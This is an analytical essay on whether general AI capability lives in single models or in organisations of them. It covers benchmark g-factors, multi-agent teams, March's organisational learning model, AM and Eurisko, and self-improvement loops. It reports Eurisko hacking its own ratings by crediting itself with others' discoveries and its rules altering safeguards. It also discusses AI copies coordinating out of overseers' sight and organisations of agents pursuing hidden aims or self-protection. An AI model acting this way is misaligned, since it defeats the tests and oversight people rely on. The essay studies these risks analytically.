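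This is roughly where specialised models survive. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, names two prominent examples: Tab, which suggests edits to programmers in the code editor Cursor, and OpenAI's Codex series. Codex is only partly an example, since OpenAI makes these models by training its general ones further on coding. The paper still describes the market as dominated by models that at least try to do everything. Older and simpler methods survive too. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that simple regression models, which add up a few weighted factors, still dominate some uses where mistakes have serious consequences. Hall's economic reasoning works in these cases, but they make up a smaller part of the market than he expected.

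### Do a model's abilities rise together?

A company can sell one model for many jobs even if the model has only a collection of separately trained skills. To find out whether a more general ability underlies those skills, researchers study how models' scores on different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) vary together.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for a similar factor in 19 language models, using five benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The calculation finds the weighted total of the five scores that captures the largest share of the variance, a measure of how much the models differ. Five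 unrelated tests would give a share of about 20%, and five tests with an average correlation of *r* give roughly (1 + 4*r*)/5. The share for the language models was 90%, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people.

Larger samples give lower but still high figures. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and for almost 70% in the dataset behind *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). Krakauer cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac that found 66%. Epoch AI found about half in a more varied collection that includes tests of video understanding, computer use and game playing. In the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model, it also found a median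 rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation differed only modestly between pairs of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and pairs of different kinds.

Not every study finds a single factor. An early analysis of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (*ADELE technical blog*). The average correlation was only 0.56 (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). The blog attributes such conflicts between studies partly to benchmark collections that don't cover enough kinds of ability.

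Some of the correlation comes from progress over time. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both rise with age, and newer models similarly tend to beat older ones at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicted. The average correlation was then 0.71 and the factor's share was 77%, so progress over time doesn't explain most of the pattern.

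The models in these studies are also not all independent of one another, so the effective samples are smaller than the model counts. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and noted that many were retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark described the scores well, but larger models sometimes did better on one benchmark and worse on another.

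A more basic problem is that these methods detect only differences between models. If every model fails a test, the scores don't vary, and the test has no effect on the factor. So the factor's share could be 90% even if every model were hopeless at something important. The studies show that a model that is better than other models at one tested skill is probably better at the rest too, but they don't show that any model is good at everything a person can do.

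Krakauer argues that the general factor has begun to weaken as models specialise. On four of the benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, though the later figure is based on only four models. Krakauer also removed the general factor, found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and took this as evidence of underlying specialisation. But the negative average is mostly a result of the arithmetic. Removing a factor that weights the five scores almost equally leaves remainders that add up to about zero for each model, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero always have an average correlation of −0.25.

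### One ability or many purchases?

A strong common factor in benchmark scores still has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and the scores would look about the same under either. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things.

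Hall's forecast would be partly right in a contingent world. Buyers would be paying for particular skills, each of which developers had tuned for them, but they would get those skills in one model instead of many.

Epoch AI found a small sign of such a world in a second, weaker pattern in the scores. Models that scored high on this pattern were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them were versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI doesn't regard this as strong evidence and gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data. That spending is also ambiguous evidence, because training on one skill may improve others. A benchmark for something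 unusual that no developer had trained for would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what the training data contains.

If the contingent view is right, models can still become very broad, but each improvement costs money, and they would stop getting broader if the money ran out. A system trying to improve itself might then get better at one part of AI research without getting much better at the rest.

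### Where current models are still narrow

Developers get some of their largest gains from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and those gains are uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, but not on a fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts at an unusual programming problem and no outside tools. The WeirdML data covers only about a year before the speed-up, so a change could easily go undetected. But a computer scores WeirdML too, so if the difference is real, it may depend more on what developers have trained models to do than on whether the answers can be checked automatically.

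Models also learn little from doing a job, since their weights normally stay fixed during use. In an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton objected even to the phrase "continual learning", because he considers all learning continual. By Hall's standard, learning so little during use is a serious gap, since a universal learner must keep learning after its makers have finished with it.

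Reliability is another weakness. It lags behind agents' accuracy, so researchers including Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to measure the two separately, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026).

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study by a larger team that included Kapoor and Narayanan. The team gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

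The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then ruled them out after testing them on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers that the agents consulted pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

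This is good evidence that those models were much better at engineering than at research judgement. It is weaker evidence about AI research in general, because it covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that some of the researchers are known for a particular position in this debate, and that they recruited collaborators who didn't share it. The study was done once, with models that newer ones have since surpassed, so it can't show that the gap is growing. That would take repeated measurements, which the team plans to make.

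Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. In one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients benefit sooner only if institutions also find faster ways to test drugs. This seems right for most of the economy, and helps explain why a model can be capable of a job long before many people buy it for that job. It applies less well to an AI company using its models for its own research, since no regulator or outside customer has to approve each step.

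### The mathematics of autumn 2026

General systems can do deep work in a single field, as results in mathematics show. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, was found with AI. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). At the start of December, an internal Anthropic model constructed a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, and an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* and the website GeekRadar described these two results.

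A less famous case is the most useful for judging Hall's forecast, because it involved a product that anyone can buy. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to Aaronson's post, they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they checked and simplified the work. Astra is a general-purpose model that OpenAI sells for $20 a month, whereas Hall's reasoning implies that results like this should have come from a machine built for mathematics.

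The same model is also a good example of uneven ability. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. It also tends to aim for what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant.

The results span topology, analysis and the theory of computation, so the models have considerable breadth within mathematics. But mathematics suits them unusually well. People had already posed these problems in exact terms and agreed that they mattered, and a computer can check a finished proof line by line. A successful proof therefore doesn't show that a model can choose a worthwhile question, or recognise a good answer when there is no way to check it. The public also doesn't hear about the failed attempts.

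On the other hand, a proof checker doesn't show which approach to try. To find these proofs, the models had to choose among many approaches and abandon those that weren't working, which the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did badly. The models that found the proofs were newer, so their judgement may have improved in general. Or training on checkable problems may have given them good judgement in mathematics but not in other work. Giving the newer models the kind of open-ended research question used in that study would help to distinguish these explanations.

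## Does general learning require an organisation?

Hall expected individual machines to stay limited and thought only organisations of them could learn without limit. Companies now run AI agents in teams, but the members are often copies of one model. Copying gives a model two of the three advantages Hall saw in the scientific community, long life and growing processing power, but does much less to provide the third, a variety of biases.

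### The scientific community as a learner

In the post for the Foresight Institute, Hall argued that the scientific community has three advantages over any individual learner: it outlives its members, it can grow, and its members have different inductive biases. Hall admitted that growth affects only speed, which doesn't matter for universality, but thought it made a huge practical difference because a community that grows exponentially can keep up with exponential growth in knowledge. The different biases help because a "marketplace of ideas" favours whichever one suits the problem.

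Much of the argument depends on this variety. Suppose any one scientist's way of thinking has a 10% chance of suiting a given problem. If fifty scientists think independently, the chance that at least one is suited to the problem is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. If all fifty think alike, the chance is still 10%. If they share five independent ways of thinking, it is about 41%.

In 2007, Hall wondered whether a single mind, even one with no limits on its lifespan or how fast it could learn, might become so set in its ways that it got stuck at a local maximum, a theory better than any small variation on it but worse than some quite different theory. A community can escape because somebody else starts from a different place. Hall's example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy in geology. Hall therefore thought that a community of research-level AIs must exist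 before self-improvement could feed on itself without limit.

If science is a universal learner, then a community can be one, but this doesn't show that only a community can. Hall accepted this, and wrote that people might find "a mechanism more elegant than a community of human-scale intellects". He also argued that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the scientific community.

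### What copying provides

A model's weights are a file, so they don't age. But long life helps a learner only if it keeps learning, and the weights normally stay fixed during use. Science accumulates knowledge because new scientists read what earlier ones wrote. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer that records what its models find and trains the next model on the records. In that arrangement, the lasting learner is the developer's whole operation, including its people, data and computers, so Hall's view holds up quite well on this point.

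Copying makes the most difference to growth. Hall's 2007 hardware estimates implied that a community of human-level AIs would need a great many supercomputers. Today, training a model takes far more computing power than running it. For example, if a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy runs on ten (both figures are invented), the same chips can run 10,000 copies on the day training ends.

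Each copy of a model starts with everything the original learned, and developers can also pool what the copies experience. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gave the example of self-driving cars, whose developer can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. So if one model reached the level of a research scientist, its developer could have a large community of such models almost immediately. Hall's requirement would then cause little delay, unless the members of the community also had to differ from one another.

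It is difficult to get variety from copies of one AI, because they have the same weights and therefore the same learned bias. They differ only in their instructions, what they have read since they started, and the randomness in how they pick each word. So ten thousand copies may be more like one scientist with ten thousand times as many hours than like ten thousand scientists.

### Why groups that agree too quickly learn less

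The research on children by Meltzoff and colleagues, which Hall cited, helps explain how one learner benefits from belonging to a community. Hall's argument also requires a reason why the community learns more when its members differ.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) provides a reason, using a simulated organisation. The organisation's world consists of 30 facts, each with the value +1 or −1. Each of its 50 members starts with a random belief about each fact, which can be +1, −1 or no opinion. The organisation also has a set of official beliefs, called its code, which starts with no opinion about any fact.

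In each period, a member who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's view with a fixed probability, called the socialisation rate. Meanwhile, the code moves towards the majority view among members who are right about more facts than the code is. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and views stop changing.

March ran each version 80 times and found that the organisation ended up knowing more when its members were slow to adopt the code. The code is more accurate than the average member, so members gain at once by copying it quickly. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it, and once everybody has adopted its mistakes, nobody is left to correct them. By far the best results came from a code that learned quickly from members who learned slowly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a group whose members all learned at the mixture's average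 rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement and the fast ones got most of the benefit, so members had no selfish reason to learn slowly.

When socialisation was fast, replacing a modest share of the members in each period also improved the code. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because they knew different things. March added that the benefit would shrink if the recruits' beliefs were already close to the code. Training a new model on text written by the old one is much like hiring such recruits. In another version, where the facts occasionally changed, the organisation's beliefs eventually became no more accurate than chance unless new members joined.

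A team of identical copies is an extreme case of March's problem. If all 50 members began with the same beliefs, the code could never get more facts right than one member did at the start, on average 10 out of 30. March's varied organisations typically ended up with more than 20 right.

However, the members in this model never observe the world, so the organisation can only sort through the beliefs they brought with them. A team of AI copies can run experiments, and on a verifiable task it can check each answer, so it can discover mistakes that all its members share. But the team still has to think of the right idea before testing it. March's result therefore applies best to questions that people settle by judgement, and to the early stage of research, when a team is deciding what to try.

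Later simulations support the main finding. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, an extension of March's model, found that a low rate of turnover offsets fast socialisation and that free experimentation helps as long as it isn't excessive. *Cautious Exploitation* found that slow updating of beliefs works well in many different settings when combined with a strong preference for options that already look good.

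### How alike are the answers of copies?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are when a question has no single right answer. They gave 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users to more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers used another program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these numbers to score how similar two answers were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

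These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request would score if they contained different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested such pairs and found that between 20% and 32% also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but much of it comes from answering the same request.

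Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Neither study collected answers from people, who might well think of a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so a team of copies could be prompted to give more varied answers than it would by default.

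### Teams that propose research

Research ideas are a better test of Hall's argument than metaphors. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal together. Most of the agents ran on one model, DeepSeek-V3. For each kind of group, the researchers collected 50 proposals on each of 20 topics and calculated the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct ideas a set contains.

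Groups of agents playing junior researchers, with nobody in charge, scored 8.08. Groups playing experts scored only 4.65, even though the experts came from different fields. A language model that graded the proposals rated the experts' slightly higher on quality, by 8.50 to 7.88 out of 10. In a flat group, agents playing senior researchers produced more varied ideas than those playing juniors, so seniority alone doesn't explain the experts' low score. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

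Their remedies resemble March's. Groups started with more varied ideas when agents wrote their own down before reading anyone else's, and splitting into subgroups kept agents criticising one another for longer. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, though. Agents can also converge without a leader. According to research reviewed in *When Models Choose the Question* (2026), decentralised populations of agents develop shared names for things and shared biases.

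Larger groups added very little variety. When Chen and colleagues increased the group from three agents to seven, the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The per-agent figure exaggerates the problem, because a group writes one proposal whatever its size and there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

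A developer could avoid some of this by keeping its agents apart. March also argued that in contests where only the best result counts, several independent projects can beat one coordinated effort even if their average result is worse, because they are more likely to include an exceptional one. If a computer can check the results, a developer can run thousands of separate attempts and keep the one that works. Otherwise, somebody has to recognise the best idea, and a group of copies may overlook it for the same reason that most of them didn't think of it.

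### Teams that carry out tasks

Besides adding variety, members of a team can divide up the work and catch one another's mistakes. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that talked as equals, agents under a coordinator, and agents that had a coordinator but could also talk to each other. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with matching computation budgets for the single agent and the teams.

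| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

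The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but it varied widely with the task. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study the news about a company while another reads its official filings and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. The crafting game doesn't split up this way, since making a wall means looking up the recipe, putting the materials in place and crafting the wall, in that order. Teams turned this into separate jobs, some of them pointless, and used up their budget on messages.

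Agents working separately also amplified errors 17.2 times by the study's measure, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work before combining it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues concluded that extra agents start to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, teams should become less useful on any given task as models improve, which is the opposite of what Hall's view suggests. But six benchmarks are too few to establish a threshold. The office tasks also don't fit it, since a team of equals did better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. And better models would take on harder tasks, where a single agent still fails often.

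Because the budgets were equal, these results show whether a team uses a fixed amount of computation better than one agent does. A developer trying to speed up its research would instead want to know whether more agents and more chips get more done, and they may well do so even if the team is inefficient. The comparisons also used one model at a time in each arrangement, so they mostly measure the division of labour among copies and can't show how much a team would gain from members with different biases.

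### Several viewpoints inside one model

Some of the variety that Hall wanted may arise inside a single model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with related models not trained to reason this way. They gave the models 8,262 problems and used another model to look for signs of conversation in the reasoning. The reasoning models posed and answered their own questions, switched viewpoints and reconciled conflicting ideas much more often than the other models, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of the reasoning. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions.

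To test whether this habit improves reasoning, the researchers experimented on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it. In a game of combining numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model questioned itself more. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%. In a separate experiment, models developed conversational habits when the training rewarded only correct answers in the right format.

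The extra accuracy may come more from checking than from different viewpoints. Strengthening the pattern also made the model verify its work much more often, and arithmetic is easy to verify. The voices also share one set of weights, so none has knowledge the others lack. But they can try different approaches to a problem, which Hall thought was a large part of a community's purpose.

Criticism is useful only if the system acts on it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues received sound criticism from AI reviewers but kept to their original approach, so they stayed at something like a local maximum.

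### Services, civilisation and societies of agents

Other writers have also attributed general intelligence to something larger than a single mind. In Drexler's version, called comprehensive AI services, general intelligence consists of many services that each do a limited job, including developing new services. A translation service might contain a great deal of knowledge about chemistry and history but have no goal beyond translating the text it is given. When people need something new, development services build and test a product for them, and no agent has to rewrite itself.

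About half of this has come true. Developers do separate the training of models from their use, as Drexler expected. But the models are general-purpose, so one that has been instructed only to translate a letter is also able to write software and do much else.

François Chollet, who created a widely used neural-network library, made a stronger claim in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, which describes human intelligence as "largely externalized, contained not in our brain but in our civilization". Chollet argued that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, tools, other people and a culture, and that the bottleneck is now our environment, so a better brain would not achieve much by itself. He added that civilisation as a whole has been improving itself for a long time.

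Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. One of his examples was the board game Go. Human masters learn it from other players and from a vast record of past games, and the program AlphaGo also started from such a record. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started with no human games. In three days of playing against itself, this single learner rebuilt what the community of human players had accumulated and reached a level far above any human.

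Go is unusually suitable for this because the rules are exact, a game takes very little compute to play and the winner is always clear. A system would need laboratories to rediscover chemistry, so Chollet's argument is stronger there. But language models weaken his argument in a way that neither side discussed in 2017. They learn from a large part of what civilisation has written down, so some of the intelligence that Chollet placed outside the brain is now inside the model.

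*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) treats language models as the latest stage of a long social process. In its account, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of organising minds, first in larger groups of primates, then through language, and later through writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand how the accounts served the economy, but the system as a whole worked. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents. They consider the idea of one mind raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong".

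The history Evans and colleagues cite is good evidence about people, who can't copy their brains or merge their memories. Organising was the only way for them to become much more capable quickly. It is weaker evidence about machines, which can be copied with everything they have learned. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and then recombine the results. One could call that a society or, just as well, a single system working in parallel. Two of the three also worked on the study of conversation inside reasoning models. If one model can contain a society, a single system could satisfy both their theory and Hall's.

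### An organisation can act as one agent

Even if general learning requires an organisation, that organisation would not necessarily be safe. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that it "matters little" whether we think of a system as a hundred agents or as one, if from outside it behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way. Evans and colleagues partly agree, writing that a corporation or a state acts with a collective agency that none of its members can fully control.

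Drexler answered that a group of agents need not behave like one agent. Each service can have a narrow aim, other services can check its work, and people can control which information and resources it receives. Drexler also argued that secret cooperation between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. But he accepted that organisations may come to pursue goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources and protecting themselves. He also wrote that we need further study of the conditions that would prevent a system of services from behaving like an agent.

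Variety among an organisation's members could provide some protection. In March's model, an organisation learns best when its members take a while to adopt the official view, and a group that independent might be hard to unite behind a hidden aim. The similarity between copies of one model narrows their search for ideas, which may make them worse at learning in Hall's sense. But it may also make coordination easier, because each copy can guess what the others will do without exchanging messages that people could read.

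But members can disagree about methods and still share a purpose. The Manhattan Project's scientists came from many fields and argued about how to build an atomic bomb, but they worked under a single command and built one in about three years. An AI organisation could likewise combine different models, or copies with different instructions, under one coordinator that sets their tasks. In the experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, that arrangement produced the largest gain of any team. If the coordinator had bad aims, the variety among the members would mostly make the organisation better at pursuing those aims.

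## Can a learning system keep improving itself, or do the gains stop?

AI systems can already improve parts of themselves, sometimes by a large margin. But in the best-documented cases, the gains either levelled off or depended on people to supply something essential, most often the test for whether a change was an improvement.

Researchers who call unlimited self-improvement a bootstrap fallacy usually cite AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Hall found this ironic, because they had come closer than any other programs to the kind of learning AI researchers wanted.

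### What AM and Eurisko found, and why they stalled

In the mid-1970s Lenat wrote AM, a program meant to discover mathematics. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and 243 heuristics, which were rules of thumb that suggested what to try next and rated the results. Each concept had a short definition in the programming language Lisp. AM would change a definition slightly, look for examples of the new concept and keep it if it seemed promising. For instance, it could replace "set" with "list" in the definition of a set whose members are all sets. Within a couple of hours it had defined about three hundred more concepts. Roughly half were already well known to mathematicians, including the natural numbers, and AM went on to conjecture that every number has a unique prime factorisation.

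Then AM's good ideas became rare. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributed both the success and the stall to how AM wrote down its concepts. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp definition often gives another meaningful mathematical idea. As AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them seldom gave anything useful. AM also needed new heuristics for the areas of mathematics it had opened up. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, called AM's inability to find these heuristics its ultimate limitation.

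Lenat designed Eurisko to overcome this by treating heuristics as concepts that the program could also modify. The first results were terrible, because many heuristics contained more than a page of code. Lenat gradually split them into small labelled parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful rules again.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Most players entered about 20 large ships, each with one huge weapon. Eurisko's fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko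 won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

Lenat contributed to these wins by going through the program's output every morning, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding good ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit. Most of the discoveries were also loopholes in the game's rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

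Eurisko achieved less in other fields. After about 500 hours on mathematics, it had found 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Every time it modified its own control code, it introduced a bug. One new heuristic quickly earned nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat eventually discovered that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. The rules could change almost any safeguard, so Lenat had to stop them from modifying a small part of the program.

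AM raised hopes of super-intelligent machines, but Haase (1987) noted in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. About four decades later, AI systems that use a different method did begin to settle famous open problems. So the failures of AM and Eurisko are good evidence about programs that make small blind changes to code, but much weaker evidence about self-improvement in general.

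### Evolution and living cells as counterexamples

Hall answered the bootstrap argument partly with examples from biology. Living cells reproduce themselves, although no manufacturing system that people have engineered can, so our experience with engineered systems doesn't show that self-reproduction is impossible. Cells also refute the general idea that a thing can't make another thing as complex as itself. But a copy is no better than the original, so the example removes an objection to unlimited self-improvement without showing that such improvement can happen.

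Evolution is a better example because it does produce improvements. Like AM, it searches by making small changes, and each structure it builds increases the number of changes it could try next. Hall argued that this growth should have stalled evolution at single-celled life. Since it didn't, something must keep the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and Hall thought programmers could probably adapt whatever that is for software.

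Hall quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who found it hard to see how small genetic changes could produce so many interesting changes in animals. Lenat's explanation of AM suggests that evolution may work partly because genes, like short Lisp definitions in mathematics, are written so that small changes are meaningful. When Lenat simulated evolution with Eurisko, the animals hardly improved with random mutations, but they improved quickly when heuristics tied related changes together, such as thicker fur and a thicker layer of fat.

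Evolution shows that a search process can keep producing new abilities for billions of years. That slow pace provides little support for a fast takeoff, though. Evolution also never ran in isolation, because organisms had to survive in a real environment that included other evolving organisms.

### What a working loop needs

These cases suggest that a self-improvement loop needs three things. The first is a source of variation that proposes changes, at least a few of which are improvements. The second is a test that separates better changes from worse ones. The third is new information from outside, without which the loop will eventually exhaust what it started with. When Eurisko played Traveller, its mutation rules supplied the variation, simulated battles were the test, and the rulebook was the outside information. Lenat noted that a program whose only experiments run in a simulator can't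 discover more than the simulator contains. With a simulator of Newtonian physics, it might rediscover Newton's laws, but not Einstein's.

The test often supplies the outside information too. A failed experiment rules out an idea and reveals something the system didn't know about the world.

A loop that meets all three requirements can still produce gains that add up without compounding. Gains compound only if each improvement also makes the system better at finding the next one.

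Language models propose much better changes to code than AM did. AM had little information about what its changes meant. A language model is trained on a vast amount of code, so it can propose changes that a programmer might plausibly try, even to a long program. This removes much of the obstacle that stopped AM and leaves the quality of the test as the main difficulty.

### The ideal case: improvement by proof

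The strictest test of a change to a program is a proof that the change will help. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. The machine starts with a formal description of its code and hardware, the available knowledge of its environment, and the goal it has to maximise. One part does ordinary work while another searches for proofs. When the search finds a proof that making a change now would serve the goal better than searching further, the machine makes the change. The change can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

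This design meets the requirement for compounding, because the machine can improve the part of itself that finds improvements. The machine also compares making each change with continuing to search, which prevents it from accepting a small gain that would block a larger one, provided its starting assumptions are true.

Those starting assumptions make the design impractical. To prove that a change in how it trains its successor will help, a system needs a formal description of the data, of how a huge network will respond to training on it, and of the tasks that users will bring. Nobody knows how to write such a description. AI researchers normally find out whether a training method works by trying it.

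Finding the proofs is a further problem. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. A Gödel machine would therefore miss some good changes because it could not find a proof. Recent AI systems are very good at finding proofs, which might help with narrow tasks such as showing that a faster piece of code gives the same results as a slower one. But they can't prove a useful statement about the world until somebody has formalised it. Builders of working systems have therefore given up Schmidhuber's guarantee and test their changes on benchmarks instead.

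### What happens without an outside test

At the opposite extreme from the Gödel machine, a model generates text and its successor trains on all of it, with no test. Zenil and colleagues show why this can't be relied on to produce improvement. Since training rewards a model for matching its data, the best possible successor exactly reproduces its predecessor's distribution (how often each kind of output occurs).

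In practice the copy is worse, because the successor sees only a finite sample. Suppose that a model can produce several kinds of output, with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. The chance that two random outputs are of different kinds is a simple measure of diversity:

*V* = 1 − Σ*qᵢ*².

If each generation exactly copies the frequencies in a sample of *N* outputs from the one before, it loses, on average, a fraction 1/*N* of the remaining diversity. With 100 outputs per generation, about half the diversity is lost after 69 generations. A kind of output missing from one sample never returns.

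This loss would hardly matter to a large developer. With a million outputs per generation, diversity would take nearly 700,000 generations to halve. But real networks also make mistakes in copying their data, and these can build up. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' outputs lose the rare cases in the original data and degenerate, which researchers call model collapse.

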